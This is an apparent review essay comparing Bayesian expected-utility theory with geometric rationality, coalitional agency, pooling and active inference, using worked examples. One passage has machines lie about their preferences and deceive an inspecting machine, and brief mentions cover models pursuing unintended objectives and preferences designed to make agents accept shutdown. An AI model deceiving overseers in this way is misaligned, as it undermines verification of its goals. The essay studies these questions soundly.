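In *Geometric Rationality*, Garrabrant (2022) gives that name to methods that tend to maximize a geometric average. The geometric average of 4 and 9 is √(4 × 9) = 6, while their ordinary average is 6.5. If any of the numbers is 0, the geometric average is 0. One of these methods is Kelly betting, a rule for how much to stake on a bet. Someone with a 60 per cent chance of winning an even-money bet maximizes her average wealth by staking everything, but under the Kelly rule she stakes only a fifth of her wealth.

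A Kelly gambler is still an expected-utility agent, because she maximizes the expected logarithm of her wealth. Garrabrant departs from expected utility when he takes a geometric average across several utility functions. The value of a lottery L is then

V(L) = EU₁(L)^w₁ × … × EUₙ(L)^wₙ,

where the weights w₁ to wₙ add up to 1 and no utility is negative. With only one utility function, this is ordinary expected utility. *unpacking geometric rationality* traces the preference for random choices to the multiplication, which lets a mixture be worth more than any of the actions in it.

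An advantage of multiplying is that the scale of each person's utilities doesn't matter. If Bob claims that a slice is worth 3 to him rather than 1, maximizing an equally weighted sum gives him the whole cake, whereas the product triples for every division, so the best division stays the same. The zero point does matter, and Garrabrant treats it as what each person would have by default. If Bob convinces Alice that he could get four slices without her agreement, they multiply her share by the number of slices he gets beyond four, and he ends up with seven.

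Garrabrant argues against Independence with the example of a married couple choosing where to live. The wife prefers Atlanta, and the husband has a stronger preference for Boston. He also has an 80 per cent chance of being offered a job in California, which he would like much more than either city. We can assign numbers to the couple's preferences and weight them equally.

| Home | Her utility | His utility | Product |
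|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Boston | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| California | 2 | 10 | 20 |

If California were out of the question, they would choose Boston. But they are now choosing a plan:

- California if possible, otherwise Atlanta: (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 3) × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2) = 2.2 × 8.4 = 18.48
- California if possible, otherwise Boston: 2 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4) = 2 × 8.8 = 17.6

They choose Atlanta as their fallback. He already has a good chance of getting what he most wants, so it seems fair for her to get her way if the job falls through. By Independence, the chance of California shouldn't affect the choice between the two cities, because it is the same in both plans.

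Suppose the job falls through, and someone offers to let the couple switch to Boston for a penny. They refuse, because they still take into account the chance he had. Like the resolute game-show contestant, they stick to their plan and lose nothing. Garrabrant thinks they should choose Atlanta even if they had never discussed a fallback, since that is what they would have agreed to.

Critics have answered that "Atlanta after a good chance at California" is a different outcome from "Atlanta", so the couple may be expected-utility agents. This reply is like adding regret to the Allais prizes, and it has the same drawback. Another objection is that both would do better if they moved to Boston and he compensated her. Garrabrant agrees that they should maximize a sum if one can transfer utility to the other at a fixed rate, but he assumes that they can't do so efficiently in a decision this big.

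He also thinks a person should sometimes treat her own conflicting desires this way, but the argument is weaker there. The husband has a reason to accept Atlanta because he made an agreement with someone who relied on it. It is less clear why a desire that lost out yesterday should affect what a person does today.

### Replies on behalf of the weighted sum

If Alice really values cake linearly, she does not object to gambling for all of it. Critics of Ngo's example point out that the group's indifference can then be useful, because the group can give the cake to whoever is easier to supply.

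Suppose a bakery is equally likely to be near Alice or near Bob each day. The group can deliver twelve slices to the person nearby or eight to the other. If it always divides its effort equally, it delivers six slices to one and four to the other, so each gets five on average. If it maximizes an equally weighted sum, it delivers all twelve to the person nearby, and each gets six on average.

The general argument is that two agents should not accept a merger if another would be better for both. If they can randomize, any merger that meets this condition maximizes some weighted sum of their utilities, by the same geometry as Wald's theorem. If several options have the same sum, they may need to toss a coin to choose between them, but they can do so before building an expected-utility agent. The sum can also favour sharing, because most people's preferences are not linear. If Alice and Bob divide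 10 units of cake and each values a share at its square root, an equally weighted sum is √5 + √5 = 4.47 for an even split and only √10 = 3.16 if one of them gets everything.

Ngo accepted these points about ideal bargaining but said that the approach fails in slightly more realistic conditions. Whoever loses the coin toss gains nothing by keeping the agreement. Alice and Bob also have to ask each other what they want, and either may lie. For example, Bob might falsely say that he gets very angry without cake.

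Concentrated power is another difficulty. Ngo describes a marriage in which each partner makes some of the decisions, so their choices sometimes conflict. They could avoid this by letting one partner decide everything while taking the other's wishes into account, but that partner would then have no incentive to keep considering the other. They may therefore prefer to share control and accept some waste, as democracies do.

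One proposed solution is for each machine to prove what it wants by letting the other watch it being rebuilt from known code. Ngo replied that this works only if the code contains an explicit utility function, which a neural network's does not. A machine that falsely claimed it would be angry without cake could also benefit from making the claim true before the inspection. His critics suggested that a very intelligent machine could work out another's original goals from its training history. Ngo doubted this because the other machine may be equally intelligent and trying to deceive it.

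Both sides may be right, since the critics describe the best agreements and Ngo describes the obstacles to reaching them. But his examples raise a problem for the claim that advanced agents will not pursue dominated strategies. If an agent consists of parts that can't trust each other, it may keep following one plan even when another available plan would be better for every part, because none of them will risk the change.

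### Coalitional agency

Ngo had already considered groups of subagents in *Coalitional agency*, where he discusses what might stop increasingly intelligent AIs from converging on a single simple goal. In March 2025 he proposed a broader theory under the same name. It treats every agent as a coalition of subagents that compete and cooperate, and each subagent as a smaller coalition. He wants a "scale-free" theory, in which the same principles apply to a person's desires, a person, a company and a country.

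He suggests that subagents should agree on a method for making decisions instead of a shared utility function, because they can't foresee every choice they will face. The method should be incentive-compatible, meaning that each subagent does best by following it honestly. In "I cut, you choose", for example, Alice cuts the cake and Bob chooses a piece, so Alice has a reason to cut it evenly and neither has to believe anything the other says.

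Ngo proposes three mechanisms for a complete agent. Its subagents trade in a prediction market to form beliefs, as in Garrabrant induction. They bid for the right to carry out a plan, as in bounded inductive rationality, because a plan usually fails unless one subagent controls all of it. They vote on values because no later event will show which values were correct, so a market could not pay out.

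| Mechanism | What researchers have proved | What is still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Market for predictions | No efficient trader can exploit a Garrabrant inductor | That subagents with desires of their own would trade honestly |
| Auction for actions | An agent can learn to get rewards it can easily identify | That honest bids are best for every subagent |
| Vote for values | Nothing specific to this proposal | Which voting rule to use, and whether subagents would vote honestly |

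The results in the table cover each mechanism separately, and Ngo does not prove that the mechanisms work together. He calls the auction a hunch. One commenter objected that a subagent might bid more than a plan is worth to mislead the others and gain later. A subagent that cares what the agent does might also trade at a loss to influence the agent's beliefs. Voters can be dishonest too, for example by voting for their second choice when their favourite has no chance.

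It is also unclear whether the result would be an agent. *Hierarchical Agency* calls for a theory in which the whole is the same kind of thing as its parts, and rejects theories in which agents vote and produce only a contract. Ngo acknowledges that a decision procedure has no obvious beliefs or goals of its own.

Another objection is that different scales may need different principles. The parts of an animal's body live or die together, so evolution strongly favours cooperation between them, whereas members of a community can succeed at each other's expense. A theory that treats both cases alike may fail to explain why an animal is so much more unified than a community.

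### When do the parts gain?

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) later developed part of the idea mathematically in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They represent an agent by a probability distribution over outcomes. The agent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of its probability, so the agent prefers outcomes it considers likely. They chose log-probability partly because developers usually train language models to give high log-probabilities to real text.

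They compare two ways of combining agents with weights β₁ to βₙ that add up to 1. Linear pooling takes an average of the probabilities. Logarithmic pooling multiplies them:

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z,

where Z makes the results add up to 1. An agent gains if its average utility is higher under the pooled distribution than under its own.

For example, suppose two equally weighted parts of a person both like Italian food best but disagree about the alternatives.

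| Distribution | Italian | Thai | Indian | Average utility for the first part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First part | 69.9% | 30% | 0.1% | −0.62 |
| Second part | 69.9% | 0.1% | 30% | |
| Linear pool | 69.9% | 15.05% | 15.05% | −1.47 |
| Logarithmic pool | 95.3% | 2.4% | 2.4% | −0.53 |

Under logarithmic pooling, each part almost rules out the other's alternative food, and both gain. Under linear pooling, both lose. Lee and colleagues prove that linear pooling can never benefit one member without harming another, and compare it to choosing a dictator at random. Under logarithmic pooling, all members can gain if there are at least three outcomes, but not if there are only two. For example, if two agents give Italian food probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8, and the only alternative is Thai, the pooled probability must lie between these numbers, so the second agent loses.

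They also prove that some sets of agents can't form a group that benefits every member, whatever the weights. When a subagent gains by joining a group, one of its own subagents may still lose, which is awkward for a theory meant to apply at every scale.

These results do not cover markets, auctions, votes or lying. Taking logarithms turns the formula into a weighted sum of the members' utilities, the rule that Ngo criticized in the cake example. But here the combined agent spreads its probability over all the outcomes instead of always choosing the one with the highest sum.

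The measure of benefit is also unusual, because an agent's own distribution is not the one that would satisfy it most. If the person were certain to have Italian food, each part's average utility would be −0.36, which is higher than under its own distribution. The parts therefore gain from pooling mainly because pooling makes their shared favourite more likely.

### Active inference

The idea of representing goals by probabilities comes from active inference, a theory that grew out of the neuroscientist Karl Friston's work on the brain. On this theory, the brain constantly predicts what it will sense. When a prediction is wrong, the brain can either change the prediction or act to make it come true. A prediction that is very hard to change therefore works as a goal. For example, someone who firmly "predicts" that she will be warm puts on a coat when she feels cold.

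In formal versions, an agent has a preferred distribution P\*, which gives high probabilities to the outcomes it wants. It chooses the action a with the lowest expected free energy, G(a). If the agent can observe the state of the world directly, this is

G(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) ln [P(s | a) / P\*(s)].

Here P(s | a) is the probability of state s if the agent takes action a. The formula measures how far the expected results are from the preferred distribution, and it is 0 when they match. We can also write it as

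G(a) = −Σₛ P(s | a) ln P\*(s) − H(a),

where H(a) is the entropy of the results, a measure of how spread out they are. If we treat ln P\*(s) as the utility of state s, the sum is the expected utility of the action. An agent that ignored H(a) would therefore maximize expected utility.

Including H(a) can change the choice. Suppose an agent's preferred distribution is 70 per cent tea and 30 per cent coffee.

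| Option | Expected utility | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|
| Tea for certain | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 70% tea, 30% coffee | −0.61 | 0 |
| Coffee for certain | −1.20 | 1.20 |

An expected-utility agent with these utilities chooses tea, but the active-inference agent chooses the lottery because the lottery matches its preferred distribution exactly. It prefers the lottery to either outcome, so it violates Independence in the same way as the group that wanted to toss a coin for the cake.

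If the agent can't observe the state directly, its expected free energy has two parts. Risk is the difference between expected and preferred states, as before. Ambiguity is how uncertain its observations would be even if it knew the state. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues, 2024) illustrates ambiguity with a person who has lost her keys at night and looks first under a street lamp, where she can see clearly whether they are there.

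Under some further assumptions, minimizing risk and ambiguity is the same as maximizing the expected log-probability of the agent's observations under P\* plus the information it expects to gain. Learning how a hidden fair coin landed provides ln 2, or about 0.69, units of information. The agent would give up almost that much expected utility to find out, even if the answer affected nothing else it wanted or did. An expected-utility agent gives up utility for information only if the information might change a later choice, unless it also wants knowledge for its own sake.

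### Does either theory contain the other?

Da Costa and colleagues write that active inference "englobes" the principles of expected utility theory. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) also claim, in *Active Inference*, that it subsumes expected utility maximization. Ngo accepts a version of this claim that sets aside the value of information, but he thinks active inference doesn't explain how the goals inside an agent compete. Coalitional agency is meant to explain this.

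*Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (Kuhn, 2025) examines the examples used to support the claim. In one, an agent has two moves in a T-shaped maze, with a reward of 1 in either the left or right arm and a penalty of 1 in the other. The agent can't leave an arm once it has entered, but it can first check a cue that shows where the reward is. An expected-utility agent would check the cue, because checking and then collecting the reward is worth 1, while guessing is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. Supporters of active inference had said that such an agent would see no reason to check.

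In another version, the agent can leave the wrong arm, and if it guesses correctly it collects the reward twice. Guessing gives it 2 or 0 with equal probability, while checking the cue first gives it 1 for certain. An agent that values rewards linearly is indifferent. If its utility is the square root of the reward, guessing has an expected utility of 0.5 × √2 ≈ 0.71 and checking has a utility of 1, so it checks the cue. Economists have long used utility functions of this shape to represent caution.

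Kuhn also describes a paraglider choosing between two mountains. The paraglider has a 60 per cent chance of reaching the top of a 1 km mountain, or a 40 per cent chance of reaching the top of a 1.5 km mountain, and gets nothing if she fails. Both options have an average height of 0.6 km and the same entropy over outcomes, so an active-inference agent whose log-preferences are proportional to height is indifferent. A risk-averse expected-utility agent chooses the lower mountain.

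This example depends on how we choose the preferred distribution. If log-preferences followed the square root of height, the active-inference agent would choose the lower mountain too. Kuhn notes this but doubts that it fits the philosophy behind active inference, which tries to derive behaviour from physics rather than from each agent's tastes.

He finds a closer connection with a form of bounded rationality in which the agent maximizes expected utility minus a penalty for the information it uses in deliberating. If this agent can observe the state directly and has the same preferences as an active-inference agent, the two make the same choices. If it can't observe the state, its objective differs from the active-inference agent's by one term, which encourages it to keep a wider range of observations possible. So neither theory simply contains the other, and how close they are depends on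 what the agent can observe and what we let its utilities represent.

Da Costa and colleagues make the broadest claim for active inference, which is that we can rewrite any reinforcement-learning algorithm that meets its assumptions as an active-inference algorithm with some implicit predictions and preferences. The difficulty Shah raised with his twitching robot applies here, because we could choose the preferences after seeing the behaviour.

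## Whether the theorems are a reason to prefer Bayesian frameworks

Researchers can use the Bayesian framework to model real agents as expected-utility agents that update by Bayes' rule without believing that those agents satisfy the axioms, just as physicists can ignore friction in a calculation while knowing that it exists. The theorems might still be a good reason to study agency in these terms rather than in terms of coalitions, active inference or some theory not yet developed.

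### The case for the Bayesian framework

Yudkowsky begins *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* by asking why anyone should use expected utility, since its popularity among academics is no reason for a machine to follow it. He answers that many theorems lead to the same structure from different starting points. Von Neumann and Morgenstern start from a ranking of lotteries, Dutch book arguments from betting losses, Cox from rules for combining beliefs, and Wald from average losses. Yudkowsky compares the theorems to spotlights trained on a single object, and he thinks no competing theory has nearly as many theorems supporting it.

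The framework also lets us measure mistakes. *Agency and Coherence* describes someone who trades five apples for something on Monday, trades that for two oranges on Tuesday, then trades the oranges for four apples, losing one apple overall. Training that penalizes such losses makes the parts of an agent consistent with each other, so that the agent imperfectly maximizes a utility function.

We can measure mistakes about evidence in the same way. The walker who sees dark clouds should raise his credence in rain from 0.6 to about 0.82, which triples the odds. If he raises it only to 0.7, the odds rise by only a little over half, so by his own figures he has given the clouds too little weight. *What do coherence arguments actually prove* quotes Yudkowsky's 2021 complaint that many of his readers "did not really get Bayesianism as thermodynamics". Thermodynamics sets a limit on the efficiency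 of heat engines. No real engine reaches the limit, but engineers use it to work out how much energy a design wastes.

Another advantage is that Bayesian frameworks describe preferences compactly. If a decision involves ten states and five outcomes, there are nearly ten million acts in Savage's sense and about 48 trillion pairs to compare. For an expected-utility agent, 12 numbers determine every comparison: nine probabilities, since the tenth must bring the total to 1, and three utilities, since the zero and the unit are arbitrary.

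Wentworth adds that the theorems can help us decide which beliefs and goals to ascribe to something. It isn't obvious what an *E. coli* bacterium believes or wants, and with some choices of beliefs and goals, it would be trivial to say that it maximizes expected utility. He wants to know in what sense the claim is approximately true of a bacterium but not of a rock. A theorem can derive particular probabilities and utilities from a condition we can check, such as that the bacterium couldn't get more of one resource without giving up some of another.

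Suppose making an enzyme to digest lactose uses 1 unit of a bacterium's energy and yields 4 units if lactose is present. A bacterium that wastes no energy will make the enzyme only when the chance of lactose is at least 1/4. We can therefore learn something about its "credences" from the conditions in which it starts making the enzyme. We can't do the same for a rock, because it makes no such trade-offs.

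Wentworth's example of such a calculation uses stock options. Suppose a share will be worth $90, $100 or $110 next month, and ignore interest. The right to buy it for $100 will be worth $10 if the share reaches $110 and nothing otherwise. If traders pay $2.50 for that right, they are treating $110 as having a probability of 1/4. If they also pay $10 for the right to buy the share for $90, they are treating $100 as having a probability of 1/2, because 1/2 × 10 + 1/4 × 20 = 10. These are the traders' real credences only if a dollar is worth the same to them whatever the share price, the assumption that caused trouble for Savage. Wentworth also concedes that existing theorems are weak, and that in practice people usually have to take some of the probabilities from elsewhere.

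The framework is also useful for experiments. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes using representation theorems to test language models systematically, since each theorem links a way of choosing to conditions that researchers can check. It cites a finding that language models apply Bayes' rule badly but do much better after training on the predictions of a Bayesian model. It also warns that a model can satisfy the axioms while pursuing objectives its developers didn't want.

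This is a strong case, but the theorems are less independent than it suggests. Von Neumann, Morgenstern and Savage assume Completeness, Wald assumes numerical losses, Cox assumes that degrees of belief are real numbers, and the standard Dutch book argument assumes that an agent has one fair price for every bet. All of them start with an agent that can make precise comparisons, so their agreement is little evidence against a theory on which an agent can't compare some things. EJT also denies that any of them proves the first premise of the coherence argument.

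### What the framework takes as given

Ngo has had doubts about Bayesian accounts of reasoning for most of the past decade. He divides the Bayesian view of belief into five claims. Other theories already reject four of them.

| Claim | Who rejects it |
|---|---|
| Propositions are either true or false | Ngo |
| We should have a credence in each proposition | Traditional epistemologists, who study knowledge rather than degrees of belief |
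| Credences are personal degrees of belief | Frequentists, who identify probabilities with long-run frequencies |
| Credences obey the laws of probability at every moment | Supporters of Garrabrant induction |
| Credences change only by Bayes' rule | Radical probabilists |

Ngo rejects the first claim because many useful statements are only nearly true, such as "the Earth is a sphere". *Solutions to problems with Bayesianism* raises a similar problem about science. If we know that Newton's mechanics is false, its probability is 0, and no number of correct predictions can raise it. A belief in fairies that make square circles also has probability 0, although Newton's theory is surely less wrong.

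He therefore proposes that we reason mainly with models, such as a sphere that represents the Earth or a set of equations for the weather, and judge each model as a whole by how close it is to the truth. If we break a good model into separate propositions, we may get bad ones. For example, the sphere model implies that the Earth has no mountains, because every point on a sphere's surface is equally far from its centre.

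A more serious difficulty is that Bayes' rule only redistributes credence among theories we already have, when the hard part is constructing a theory worth testing. Bayesians often measure evidence in bits, where one bit rules out half the possibilities. This works well for guessing a stranger's name, because learning their sex rules out about half the names. But Ngo points out that if every physicist with a doctorate in the field had contributed even one usable bit towards uniting general relativity with quantum mechanics, they would have succeeded long ago.

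For example, a machine prints H, T, H, T and so on, and a forecaster considers only two hypotheses about it. Either each letter is H with probability 0.5, or each is H with probability 0.9, independently of the others. After 100 letters, the evidence favours the first hypothesis by a factor of (0.25/0.09)⁵⁰, which is more than 10²². She is now practically certain that nobody can predict the next letter better than chance, even though the letters alternate. She has followed Bayes' rule throughout, and her credences have always obeyed the laws of probability.

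Ngo argues that goals have the same problem, because agents describe what they want using the same concepts as their beliefs. Suppose a doctor wants to cure hysteria, but her profession abandons that diagnosis and divides her patients among epilepsy, depression and several other conditions. A utility function that counts cases of hysteria doesn't settle how much she should care about each new condition. We could reply that she really cared about her patients' suffering, so the new diagnoses are only information, but the framework offers no method for finding in advance a description of her goal that would survive the change.

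Conflict within an agent is difficult to describe for a similar reason. In the marriage where the partners share control so that neither can take over, we can easily calculate what the couple lose when their choices clash. But if we treat them as a single agent with one utility function, our description no longer includes two separate partners, so it can't represent one taking over from the other.

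### How good theorems could mislead researchers

These examples suggest that comparing frameworks by their theorems makes the disadvantages of leaving the Bayesian framework easier to see than the disadvantages of keeping it. The framework's advantages are easy to state and prove, because an agent either loses the apple or doesn't. But the proofs require us to fix the states, the utilities and the decision-maker in advance, so they leave out the value of a new concept or of an arrangement that keeps two partners honest.

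The word "incoherent" makes this worse, because it sounds like a criticism but often means only that no single probability function and utility function fit the agent's choices. The doctor's choices over her whole career may be incoherent in this sense, even though her goals improved. The word also applies to agents that lose nothing, such as the woman who can't compare an egg with an album but follows Thornley's policy.

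Researchers may then treat whatever the framework leaves out as a practical detail. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses chess as an example. In 1913 Ernst Zermelo proved that in chess, either one player can force a win or both can force a draw. Two ideal Bayesians who cared only about winning would know which was the case, so they would agree to a draw or one would resign before the first move. We could describe human players as ideal players who make errors, but then the errors would include almost everything interesting about chess.

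Ngo had given a similar warning in *Against strong bayesianism*, using the example of Blockhead, an imaginary machine that always answers correctly by looking up a stored answer for each possible input, without doing anything like thinking. He concludes that an "idealised version" of a process may be a different type of thing from the process. More recently, he has said that problems of trust and incentives count as "messy details" in expected utility maximization, whereas in coalitional agency they count as hints that something is missing.

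The final step is that few people then work on alternatives. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* suggests that the focus on agents with a single fixed goal "set the field back a bit", and predicts that much of the safety research on such agents will be useless for real systems. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly criticise attempts to align AI with human preferences. They argue that preferences leave out much of what people's values mean to them, and that expected utility theory gives no guidance about which preferences are acceptable. They describe several alternatives as ready for further research.

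Something like this could happen with any standard that favours explicit reasoning. *Limits to legibility*, which isn't about coherence theorems, gives the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go by searching through possible moves and using a neural network to judge positions. We can follow the search as a series of board positions, but we can't follow the network's judgement step by step, because it depends on experience of a huge number of games. Someone who trusted only reasoning they could follow would keep the search and discard the network's judgement, which gave the program much of its strength.

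### Can a Bayesian model handle vague concepts?

Wentworth agrees with Ngo that we should think in terms of large models, but he doesn't think this requires degrees of truth. If someone says that a shop is 500 metres away, the useful question is how many metres off that might be. Similarly, the Earth's radius is about 6,378 km at the equator and 6,357 km at the poles, so all points on its surface are equally far from the centre to within about half a per cent. "The Earth is a sphere" and "every point on its surface is equally far from the centre" are both true if we read them loosely and both false if we read them exactly. We would conclude that there are no mountains only if we read the first loosely and the second exactly.

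Ngo answers that there is often no fact about which reading is correct. A friend who says that humanity will be extinct in 100 years may never have considered whether people who had uploaded their minds to computers would count as survivors. If she hasn't, nothing in her mind determines the answer.

Wentworth replies that a Bayesian model can include a variable for what she meant, and that even someone who knew every physical fact could remain uncertain about it. He compares this variable to the temperature in a simple model of a gas, where the temperature determines how widely the particles' velocities vary. Even if we knew every velocity, we could only estimate the temperature. The remaining uncertainty would be about 8 per cent with 100 particles and less than 0.1 per cent, but not zero, with a million.

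A year after his original essay, Ngo objected that this confuses vagueness with uncertainty. If Wentworth had a credence of 0.8 to 0.9 in "the Earth is a sphere", he would need at least as high a credence in the clearly false claim that "every point on its surface is equally far from the centre". This objection is much weaker if we interpret each sentence in one way at a time, as Wentworth's approach allows.

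Wentworth grants, however, that Bayesianism by itself offers almost no help with building models or interpreting words. In its defence he claims only that it doesn't hinder either task. The forecaster could predict the alternating letters if her list of hypotheses were longer, but someone would have to think of the pattern or run a search large enough to include it. So he and Ngo largely agree about what Bayesianism lacks, but disagree about whether a new framework would supply it.

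### Are the rivals too vague, or not really rivals?

Ngo concedes that he can't define degrees of truth, and that most formal accounts of them seem useless. One account does give a precise value to the sentence "This sentence is false". If its truth value is v, it must also be 1 − v, so v is 1/2. But to avoid new paradoxes, this logic has to exclude sentences such as "This sentence is less than completely true". The account may help with self-reference, but it doesn't help people find better scientific theories, such as a better theory of gravity.

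The objection to coalitional agency is that a successful coalition looks like a single agent. The researcher Cole Wyeth gives the example of the Portuguese man o' war, a colony of small organisms that work together so well that people easily mistake it for a jellyfish. He also points out that useful agents don't need subagents. A basic chess program has a separate goal and no subagents. The same is true of a program that learned a variety of games from scratch by approximating AIXI, an idealized Bayesian agent that considers every computable way the world might work.

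Ngo accepts that coalitions and AIXI-like agents would behave alike if they planned well enough. He thinks this would take ability well beyond what he would call superintelligence, because an agent would have to plan in the real world as precisely as the best chess programs calculate. In less capable agents, a part that can't follow a clever plan may still be right to warn that such plans usually fail. He also says we don't yet know what it means to behave "approximately" like an ideal Bayesian, because the Bayesian agents we can describe don't form new concepts.

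Wyeth later became increasingly convinced that Bayesianism isn't a complete theory of intelligence. He now doubts that an agent inside the world can ever have the truth among its hypotheses, which the usual guarantees for Bayesian learning require. He still favours Bayesian methods where a reasonable list of hypotheses contains the truth. His change of mind supports Ngo's criticism of the Bayesian framework, but he remains unconvinced by coalitional agency, Ngo's replacement for it.

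### Should we expect a better theory?

*We are confused about agency* (2026) criticizes the common claim in its title. Its author is about 65 per cent confident that "confused" is the wrong description. The paper compares agency to life, which has general principles, such as evolution, but also depends on many different mechanisms. The author thinks expected utility works well for ideal agents, but that there may be no elegant theory of agents with limited computing power, in which case researchers might need several theories for different aspects of agency.

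In the discussion, one commenter with views similar to Ngo's compared the problems with expected utility to the clues that led Einstein to relativity. The author replied that physics is unusual, and that most science doesn't progress by replacing one elegant theory with another. A second commenter argued that a theory of limited agents should become the theory of unlimited agents as the limits disappear. The author correctly answered that this requirement constrains what a good theory of limited agents could look like but doesn't show that one exists.

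The author pointed out that many fields already study agency using shared concepts such as probability. Another commenter replied that this is weak evidence, because people could have said the same of biology before Darwin. The comparison with biology doesn't settle the matter either. But if limited agents have no clean theory, the elegance of the Bayesian theorems isn't a reason to think the Bayesian framework describes them well.

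The author also sees AI safety as an engineering problem. It's easier to write a program we can verify than to verify an arbitrary program, so researchers might make one kind of agent safe without a theory of all agents. Critics in the discussion replied that too much of the basic science is missing. One compared AI safety today to rocketry when people had the rocket equation but were nowhere near a moon landing.

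Another defence is that stable goals matter more than a general account of how goals change. One commenter suggested that the core of a theory of agency should include whatever a mind keeps as it modifies itself, because this determines its eventual effects. For example, someone might decide never to torture anyone pointlessly and keep to that however else her character changes. A fixed utility function could then describe the goals an agent ends up with, even if it can't describe how the agent came to have them.

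This gives people who worry about AI's long-term effects a good reason to keep studying fixed goals. But an agent that wants to preserve a goal while its concepts change, like the doctor, has to translate the goal into new terms. We would still need an account of concept change to know whether the translation had preserved the goal.

### Have researchers neglected the alternatives?

If the theorems had led researchers to overlook other theories, we would expect to find known problems that few people had worked on, and quick progress once someone tried. We would also expect people to have dismissed the alternatives because they lacked coherence theorems, rather than because they failed at some task.

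The history doesn't support a sweeping version of the charge. Allais and Ellsberg published their objections in 1953 and 1961, and economists have developed alternatives to expected utility for decades. Within AI safety, *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game from outside it, with Emmy, who is part of the world she is trying to change. Unlike Emmy, Alexei can treat himself as an unchanging atom and choose whichever inputs lead to the highest reward. Garrabrant induction and infra-Bayesianism also address weaknesses in the Bayesian framework, and Ngo himself counts Garrabrant induction among the best research of its kind.

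A narrower version is more plausible. Aumann questioned Completeness in 1962, but Thornley says that writers on AI safety discussed coherence arguments for about fifteen years and were often vague about which theorems they meant. Within about a year of his 2023 challenge, Petersen had proved that agents with incomplete preferences can avoid dominated strategies, and Thornley had proposed using such preferences to make agents accept shutdown. Wentworth had already studied incomplete preferences, but these results suggest that more people could usefully have done so sooner.

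It's harder to tell whether researchers have neglected concept change. Most of the alternatives with proved results keep much of the Bayesian framework and relax one or two assumptions. We would expect this if researchers preferred problems on which they could prove theorems, but also if concept change were very difficult. *We are confused about agency* names only Kosoy and Appel as attacking the general problem of agency more or less directly, and says most others are right to choose narrower questions. Nobody in these debates has shown that a promising theory failed because its supporters couldn't offer a coherence theorem.

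An idealization can also mislead people who distrust it, as happened to Ngo. He once thought research on the foundations of agency mattered mainly for agents with infinite computing power, which he considered irrelevant, so he gave it a week in a course on AI safety only as a compromise. He later realized that some of the best work, including Garrabrant induction, was also about interactions among many agents.

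### Comparing the frameworks

The table below compares the Bayesian framework with the main alternatives. "Yes" means the framework has a substantial result or a usable method, "partly" that it has one with serious restrictions, and "planned" that its supporters hope to provide one. Under concept change, a framework gets no credit for searching a list of patterns that someone has specified in advance. A Garrabrant inductor would learn to predict the alternating letters because a trader who bet on them would grow rich, but that trader is on its list from the start. A Bayesian with a long enough list could learn the pattern too.

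The theorems are a good reason to use the Bayesian framework when we can list the outcomes in advance and want to test or summarize an agent's choices, but a poor one when the agent is still working out what the possibilities are. None of the rival theories has a result about such agents either, so the critique is a stronger case for new research than for switching to any existing theory.

| Framework | Proved guarantees | Testable predictions | Limited computation | Concept change | Internal conflict |
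|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian framework | Yes | Yes, for a fixed list of outcomes | No | No | No |
| Incomplete preferences | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Garrabrant induction | Yes, in the long run | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Bounded inductive rationality | Yes, on average | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Infra-Bayesianism | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Geometric rationality | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly |
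| Active inference | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Coalitional agency | Only for separate parts | No | Planned | Planned | Planned |
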